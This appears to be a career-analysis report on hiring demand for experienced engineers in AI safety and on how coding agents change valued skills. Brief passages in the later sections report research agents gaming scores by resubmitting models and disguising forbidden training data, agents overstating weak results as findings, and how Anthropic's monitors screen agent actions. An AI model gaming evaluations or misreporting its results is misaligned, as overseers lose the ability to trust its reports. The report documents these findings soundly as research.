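About half of the engineering posts didn't list research among the main skills, which supports the guides' claim that some jobs need no research training. Six AI companies accounted for a third of all engineering postings. At other public institutions, only about one posting in nine asked for software engineering, and very few leadership posts did. Almost half of the AI companies' postings required security skills, more than required engineering, and 129 postings asked for both. A backend engineer who already knows some security would benefit from putting it higher on her CV.

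The total is still small, at 758 postings in three years, or about 21 a month across all countries and levels of experience. MATS alone had more than 2,200 applicants for one summer programme. The comparison is rough, because MATS attracts many students and Zurek warns that the board misses jobs that employers fill in closed rounds. One advertisement may also cover several hires, and an employer may post the same job twice.

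Newer figures suggest that many of the posts are for experienced people. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 open posts, collected directly from the hiring systems of eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title and 6% were open to people early in their careers. The senior titles include directors and chiefs of staff, which makes the 46% less encouraging for a mid-career reader. Only 11 of the 69 advertisements stated a minimum number of years of experience, and a mid-career reader would easily meet the median of four.

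In 2025, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd asked 38 leaders of safety organisations which profiles were hardest to find. Barnes lists chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Software engineers were not among the main answers. This counts against treating engineers as the field's main shortage, as readers of Jones's post might have done. It doesn't prove that engineering posts are easy to fill, because the leaders ran organisations of many kinds and some may never hire engineers.

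Evidence about posts that stay unfilled is much weaker. FirstIn, a service that tracks job advertisements, reports in *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026) that OpenAI had 749 open posts on 21 August 2026. The advertisement for a researcher in robustness and safety training had been up for 3.2 years, and the one for an alignment researcher for two years. FirstIn suggests that such posts have a high bar or poor pay, or that candidates turn them down. But a growing company may also leave one advertisement up and hire from it repeatedly. Without the number of hires, we can't tell whether an old advertisement means that the post has been hard to fill.

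Asking employers directly would settle whether experienced engineers are in demand. Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025), which covers AI work of all kinds in the UK, found that 35% of organisations struggled to fill AI posts. Their main complaints were a lack of work experience (31%) and of technical skills (30%), and senior posts were especially hard to fill. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for AI safety organisations. The UK figure can't be applied to them because they also require staff to care about catastrophic risk, which a bank hiring machine-learning staff doesn't.

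### 2026: too few people to supervise

In late 2025, MATS Research held 23 interviews at laboratories, think tanks, non-profits, companies, government bodies and funders. The interviews partly explain how posts can go unfilled despite hundreds of applicants.

According to the report, each senior researcher can supervise only a few people before the quality drops, so an organisation with funding may still be unable to grow. It then hires only people who need very little guidance, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute immediately. Because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision, it most trusts its own experience of a candidate or a respected colleague's opinion.

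For example, suppose a senior researcher has ten hours a week for supervision, and a beginner needs five of them while an independent researcher needs one. The team can take two beginners or ten independent researchers. A manager who can't find independent researchers may prefer to leave the posts empty, and another 500 applications from beginners wouldn't help.

The field is short of supervisors who are researchers and can tell a promising experiment from a useless one. Ten years of work on payments software doesn't teach that judgment, so an engineer who has supervised others for years would only partly meet the need. She could take some work off these researchers by reviewing code and helping junior staff with technical problems, but she would also have to show that she needs little help herself.

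The preference for people with known references hurts her more. The interviewees said they learn far more from having worked directly with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from qualifications, interviews or even publications. They give little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". If five of the 25 good applicants for one post have references the employer trusts, and the employer chooses one of those five 80% of the time, each of the five has a 16% chance and each of the other 20 has a 1% chance. Without such a reference, the payments engineer's chance falls from the original 4% to 1%, even if she could do the job as well as anyone on the list.

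Some interviewees wanted to observe candidates for longer than a three-month fellowship allows. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. Another proposed remedy was a standard reference form on which mentors rate qualities such as speed, independence and research judgment, which would make references easier to compare. A four-week trial would let an employer judge an outsider by her work rather than her reputation, but she would need a month's leave and might have to use all of it on one employer.

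Frontier laboratories have a further reason not to hire her. The report separates safety research at these laboratories from implementation, which means turning a research idea into part of a product that millions of people use. The engineer has to make the model less likely to give harmful answers without making it worse at following instructions, writing code or stating facts. Nobody can learn this work outside a laboratory, and the laboratories fill most of these posts from their existing engineers, who already know the systems. They do so even though the work seems to suit mid-career switchers, since it requires senior software engineering skill that usually takes years in industry to develop. Outsiders with special knowledge, for example of evaluating language models, or with strong commitment to the mission can still be considered for safety research.

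The interviewees also described larger organisations where teams needed engineers and had room for more people, but there were no posts to apply for because internal rules on staff numbers blocked hiring.

MATS Research says that its report is "not a quantitative study", and it chose the organisations itself. It also benefits from the finding that they want references, because its fellowships give employers months of observation and a mentor's reference. But MATS trains mostly people in their twenties, so the finding that organisations can't absorb juniors does little to promote its work. That makes the point about supervision more credible than the point about references. Both are probably right for technical research, but these interviews can't show how far they apply to an infrastructure team, where a backend engineer might need little supervision from a researcher.

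### Engineers already inside the laboratories

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company quickly moved its own engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In a company-wide effort that its security team began in early April, Anthropic temporarily reassigned roughly 150 product engineers. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

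Much of this work would have suited an experienced outsider. The teams reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights and customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify each other before communicating. The payments engineer has probably done something similar. But an outsider would first have had to learn Anthropic's systems, and the whole effort took about as long as one hiring process takes for some candidates. The number of engineers, 150, is about the same as the number of software engineering jobs posted on the entire 80,000 Hours board in seven months.

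The case supports what the MATS interviewees said about internal hiring, though it concerns security more than alignment. It is weaker evidence about permanent jobs, because a company has least use for newcomers during an emergency, even if it wants more of them afterwards. The engineers went back, and the effort delayed Anthropic's products, which may be a reason to hire more permanent security staff. Almost half of Anthropic's postings in Zurek's data already required security skills.

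Internal moves also happened before 2026. AISafety.info's *How can I do machine learning programming work to help with AI alignment?* advises people already at an AI organisation to try to join its alignment team, and says that DeepMind tends to let staff switch from capabilities work. An outsider could take an ordinary engineering job at a laboratory and try to move later, but she might speed up AI development in the meantime, and she might never get the transfer.

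### 2026: what employers told BlueDot

BlueDot spoke to managers at more than ten organisations that do technical research, policy or communications. The managers had most difficulty finding people who can lead work independently and care deeply about AI risk. Because so few people have years of experience in AI safety, they would accept an excellent record in similar work elsewhere instead.

The engineering profile BlueDot assembled from these conversations resembles the payments engineer. It describes someone who makes sound design decisions about databases, machine-learning pipelines and large code bases, has released good code somewhere demanding, such as a large technology company or a fast-growing start-up, and can help a junior colleague with a difficult bug. Someone applying to lead a team has also built one, while someone applying as an individual engineer can turn vague requirements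 into a working system in an unfamiliar setting.

She matches nearly all of it, but lacks the machine learning and a record that shows she cares about the risk. This confirms that some employers want people like her. BlueDot doesn't say how many of the managers were hiring engineers, how many posts they had or how many people applied. It also calls the profiles illustrative composites, so any one employer may not have asked for exactly this person. The claim that experienced engineers with a strong record are welcome is right for a small group, but the claim that there is a shortage of them can't be tested.

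BlueDot and the MATS interviewees agree that independence matters most, but they disagree about what keeps capable people out. BlueDot says the biggest barrier is knowledge of the field, and offers a free 30-hour course on AI strategy to address it. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), the original write-up of the survey of 38 leaders, gives some outside support for the course's reputation, since it puts BlueDot's courses first in a list of programmes that several of the leaders recommended. But if employers mainly trust people they or their colleagues have worked with, 30 hours of reading and discussion will leave an engineer almost as unknown to them as before. The course is still a sensible start, because a referee can hardly recommend someone who can't explain why the work matters, but getting a reference will probably take longer than the course.

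### Changes since September 2026

The latest appeals are more urgent than anything Jones wrote. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode from late 2026, Rodriguez asked listeners to plan a switch within the week and to apply for several jobs before Christmas. She said most of the important work was badly understaffed and that many organisations "can't find the right people". She also warned that listeners might apply and hear nothing back. 80,000 Hours' advisers had told her that people fairly often drop out once they see how much work the switch takes.

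Both statements make sense if "the right people" means those who already understand the field and can direct their own work, the kind Rodriguez says organisations want. She gives no vacancy figures, so readers can't test her claim that organisations are understaffed. She says Coefficient Giving, which funds some of the groups she recommends, is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders.

Her argument does make it more valuable to be hired early. She thinks 2027 could be the last year in which most people can influence how AI turns out, although she admits there may be more time. Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving has pointed out that, on that assumption, someone who takes three months to switch has nine useful months left, and a month's delay uses up more than a tenth of them. The payments engineer's plan takes 48 weeks of evenings, which would leave her about one useful month. If she finds the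 forecast convincing, she should apply for infrastructure and evaluation jobs now and skip most of the plan. Either way, the episode doesn't show that employers have become more likely to hire her.

There are a few more openings for senior people. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, a list updated on 4 November, had recently added an Anthropic Residency, which pays experienced technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Both suit a mid-career reader better than a programme whose typical fellow is 27, and a placement at Anthropic could produce the kind of reference that employers trust. Larkin doesn't give the number of places on either programme, but notes that many programmes had closed their winter applications by October.

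### Figures that nobody has published

Most of this evidence comes from organisations that hire people, train them or advise them to switch. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* acknowledges this about its own sources, which lean heavily on Ryan Kidd and MATS. It also isn't independent of the vacancy count, because Zurek wrote both. Applicants who gave up appear mainly in personal accounts and in the interview study that reported the 670 applications for a single post.

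The most basic missing figure is the current size of the field. The latest good estimate Zurek could find dated from 2023. Without a newer one, it is hard to judge how much growth 21 engineering advertisements a month, or about 250 a year, represent. They would mean very fast growth if the field employed 500 engineers and almost none if it employed 20,000.

None of the main guides reports how many of its readers applied for jobs or how many got them. Successif reports how many people it has advised, and BlueDot reports how many grants it has made. The closest figure to a hiring outcome is the share of MATS alumni who work in AI safety, but MATS rejects most applicants, and few of its alumni had long careers before they joined.

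A guide's publisher could fill this gap with fairly little effort by asking 200 experienced engineers to register before they start, then contacting all of them two years later, including those who gave up. If 20 had found jobs, the success rate would be 10%, give or take about four percentage points. This would not show whether the guide had helped, since some of the 20 would have succeeded without it, but it would give later readers a better number for the cost formula than the 30% in the example.

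For a single post, the engineer can ask the employer directly. A recruiter may be willing to say how long the post has been open, how many people applied last time and how many passed the work test without getting an offer. She can also ask how many of the team's last five engineers came from inside the organisation or through someone the team already knew. If all five did, she should get to know people who could vouch for her before applying.

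## Allowing for AI systems that write code

According to most guides, experienced engineers are valuable because few people can build and run experiments on AI models. AI agents now do much of that work, writing, running and correcting code with little supervision. An engineer who starts a year of evening study now will finish in late 2027, so she has to guess what employers will want then.

### What Anthropic has measured

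Jones reported a shortage of great engineers at Anthropic in 2021. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Company leaders who also count scripts and experimental code put the share at 90% or more.

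The share of code Claude writes can overstate its share of the work. An engineer might spend a morning deciding how a service should handle failures, then have Claude write 500 lines in ten minutes, and all 500 would count as Claude's. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller, but even a doubling would let one engineer do the work of two.

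In one incident, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days. Tracing faults like this is a large part of what the payments engineer can offer a safety team.

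In September Anthropic published a broader measure, rating its AI research and development on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. That leaves about two-thirds at AL3, where people still closely directed the work.

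Every task that Claude leads still has a human supervisor, so the 26% doesn't mean a quarter of the jobs have gone. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype that Anthropic built from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic also sells Claude. A ten-person non-profit probably can't afford to use agents as heavily as Anthropic does, so the figures are best read as an early view of what smaller employers may do later.

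### Known failures and open questions

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on alignment work itself. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce ten known failures in small open models. One of these failures was sycophancy, which means agreeing with users who are wrong. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It then tried again, using what the others had found.

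The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new method closed:

**share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)**

A method that raises the share of jailbreaks a model resists from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score of a method that does poorly on any one of them. A method that closed 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another would score 10%, although the ordinary average is 26%. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

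On all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and they paid the researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, excluding processors, which is less than one researcher's eight-hour day.

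Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. The work covered only failures that somebody already knows how to measure, and people still chose those failures and the benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks mattered because methods trained against a single benchmark did not generalise. The researchers also had to catch cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and in others it disguised forbidden training data.

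Agents did much worse when they had to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS. They gave agents six days per question, $3,000 of model credit and access to processors, and asked for a publishable paper. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

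The agents tested their ideas on small datasets they hand-picked or made up, and presented weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers warned them about many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and kept the flawed design. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model credit unspent. A second attempt at one of the questions, with a different company's model, failed in much the same way.

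Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, so a reader in 2027 should look for those results before relying on these.

Models' judgment already shows signs of improving too. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Good researchers still have much better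 judgment than the models, but a career plan shouldn't assume that this will last.

### A lower barrier and a higher bar

In January 2026 Ryan Kidd told the Cognitive Revolution podcast that AI systems will "erode away the minimum technical skills required to contribute" to safety research. But hiring managers whom MATS Research had interviewed a few weeks earlier said senior engineers use AI coding tools far better than juniors. Senior engineers notice and correct an agent's bad designs, while juniors often accept the output and leave their teams to rewrite tangled code later. Their organisations expected demand for junior technical execution to fall within two to five years, between late 2027 and late 2030.

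Coding agents can lower the minimum skill needed to take part in the work while raising the standard needed to be hired. Suppose a senior engineer takes six hours to write a change and two to check it, while a junior takes ten and six. In a 40-hour week, the senior finishes five changes and the junior two and a half. Now suppose an agent writes the code after either of them spends an hour giving it instructions, but checking takes as long as before. The senior finishes about 13 changes and the junior nearly six. The junior now produces more than the senior used to, but the gap between them has roughly tripled. A team that wants 13 changes a week used to need almost three seniors and now needs one.

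The best data on real use supports Kidd more clearly than it supports the hiring managers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. A session counted as a verified success if a model judged that the user had got what they wanted and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

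Knowledge of the task mattered more than occupation. Novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, while people with intermediate knowledge or better succeeded in 28–33%. When something went wrong, experts still reached a verified success in 15% of cases and novices in 4%. Expertise here means knowing the particular problem, so a senior engineer asking her first question about a new programming language counts as a beginner, while an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert.

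The study doesn't settle the hiring managers' claim. The gap between intermediate and expert users was modest, which is hard to reconcile with "far better". But the managers' complaint was about whether another engineer could maintain the code a year later, and passing tests don't show that. The study also relied on models to judge users' expertise and occupation, and it couldn't track what happened to the code.

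Experience only helps people who use AI coding tools. Kidd pointed out that young people may have an advantage because they have worked with coding agents from the start, while some older engineers work in offices that don't use them. If the payments company bans agents, its engineer should practise with them at home. Kidd also said that some companies had begun to allow AI in coding interviews, whereas MATS's standard coding test detected its use. The engineer should therefore ask each employer for its rules and stay able to code without AI.

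### Which advice to discount

None of these studies tested career advice, so the conclusions here are inferences from them.

The ability to implement standard methods by hand has lost the most value as a qualification. Employers have less reason to pay for someone who can write a training loop from memory when an agent can write one in minutes. Practicing by hand is still worthwhile, because engineers need to notice when an agent's training run has gone wrong. Most of the gain in Anthropic's data came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of machine learning is probably a better target than mastery.

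Replicating a paper has also become weaker evidence of skill. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results when given its code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems went from about 20% on it in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Only rerunning the paper's code now shows an employer very little. The second half of the exercise, in which the engineer changes something and explains what the difference means, is worth more of her time than before.

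Advice to apply as someone who implements other people's ideas quickly will probably become outdated too. In a comment on its report, MATS Research said laboratories still want Iterators but admit that AI will largely replace those skills within a few years. The laboratories increasingly look for people who can choose good experiments as well as run them.

System design skills should stay useful longer, because somebody has to decide what the agents build and how the parts fit together. In the Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Code review is in demand for now, and Anthropic calls human review a new bottleneck, but that demand may not last. Anthropic expects Claude's code to be better than the code its engineers write within a year, and found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the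 bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Skill at checking whether a system does the right thing is likely to stay useful longer than skill at reading its code line by line.

Security may become more valuable as the number of agents grows. According to Raj, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor checks every action before it happens and blocks about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people see about 50 of them. The payments engineer will recognise this arrangement, since a fraud team also blocks some transactions at once, queues others and sends a few to a person. She also knows that the hardest part is finding out what was in the cases nobody read.

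Judging results looks like the most useful skill to develop for anyone who wants to do research. A trained biologist would probably have spotted most of the faults in the two rejected papers. Agents also supply some of the programming skill that scientists lack, so a scientist's first months in the field may now be less frustrating. Management skills also look likely to stay valuable. Kidd expects Amplifiers to become the most sought-after type within a year or two, and advises Iterators to learn to manage both people and AI systems.

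### Planning for demand a year ahead

Nobody can forecast this demand well. The share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic would pass three-quarters by August 2027 if it kept rising at the same speed, but two measurements can't establish a trend, and the remaining tasks may be harder. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, warns that existing evidence isn't enough to forecast automated AI research and depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

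Even a correct forecast of what agents can do wouldn't be enough to predict how many engineers employers will hire. In the example above, a team that wants only 13 changes a week can drop two of its three seniors, while a team with a long list of untested ideas can keep all three and finish 40. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas than it has the capacity to pursue, which suggests it would keep its engineers. An employer short of money or processors is more likely to cut staff.

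The payments engineer can reduce her exposure by applying earlier. She could send a few applications at the ten-week decision point already in her plan, even if she prefers research, and she would learn from the replies what employers want now. She could also halve the 200 hours she had set aside for ARENA and spend the other 100 on a larger experiment in which agents write most of the code. She would choose the question and the tests, check the data, and record each agent error she found and how she found it. She could then explain any entry in that record if an interviewer asked about it.
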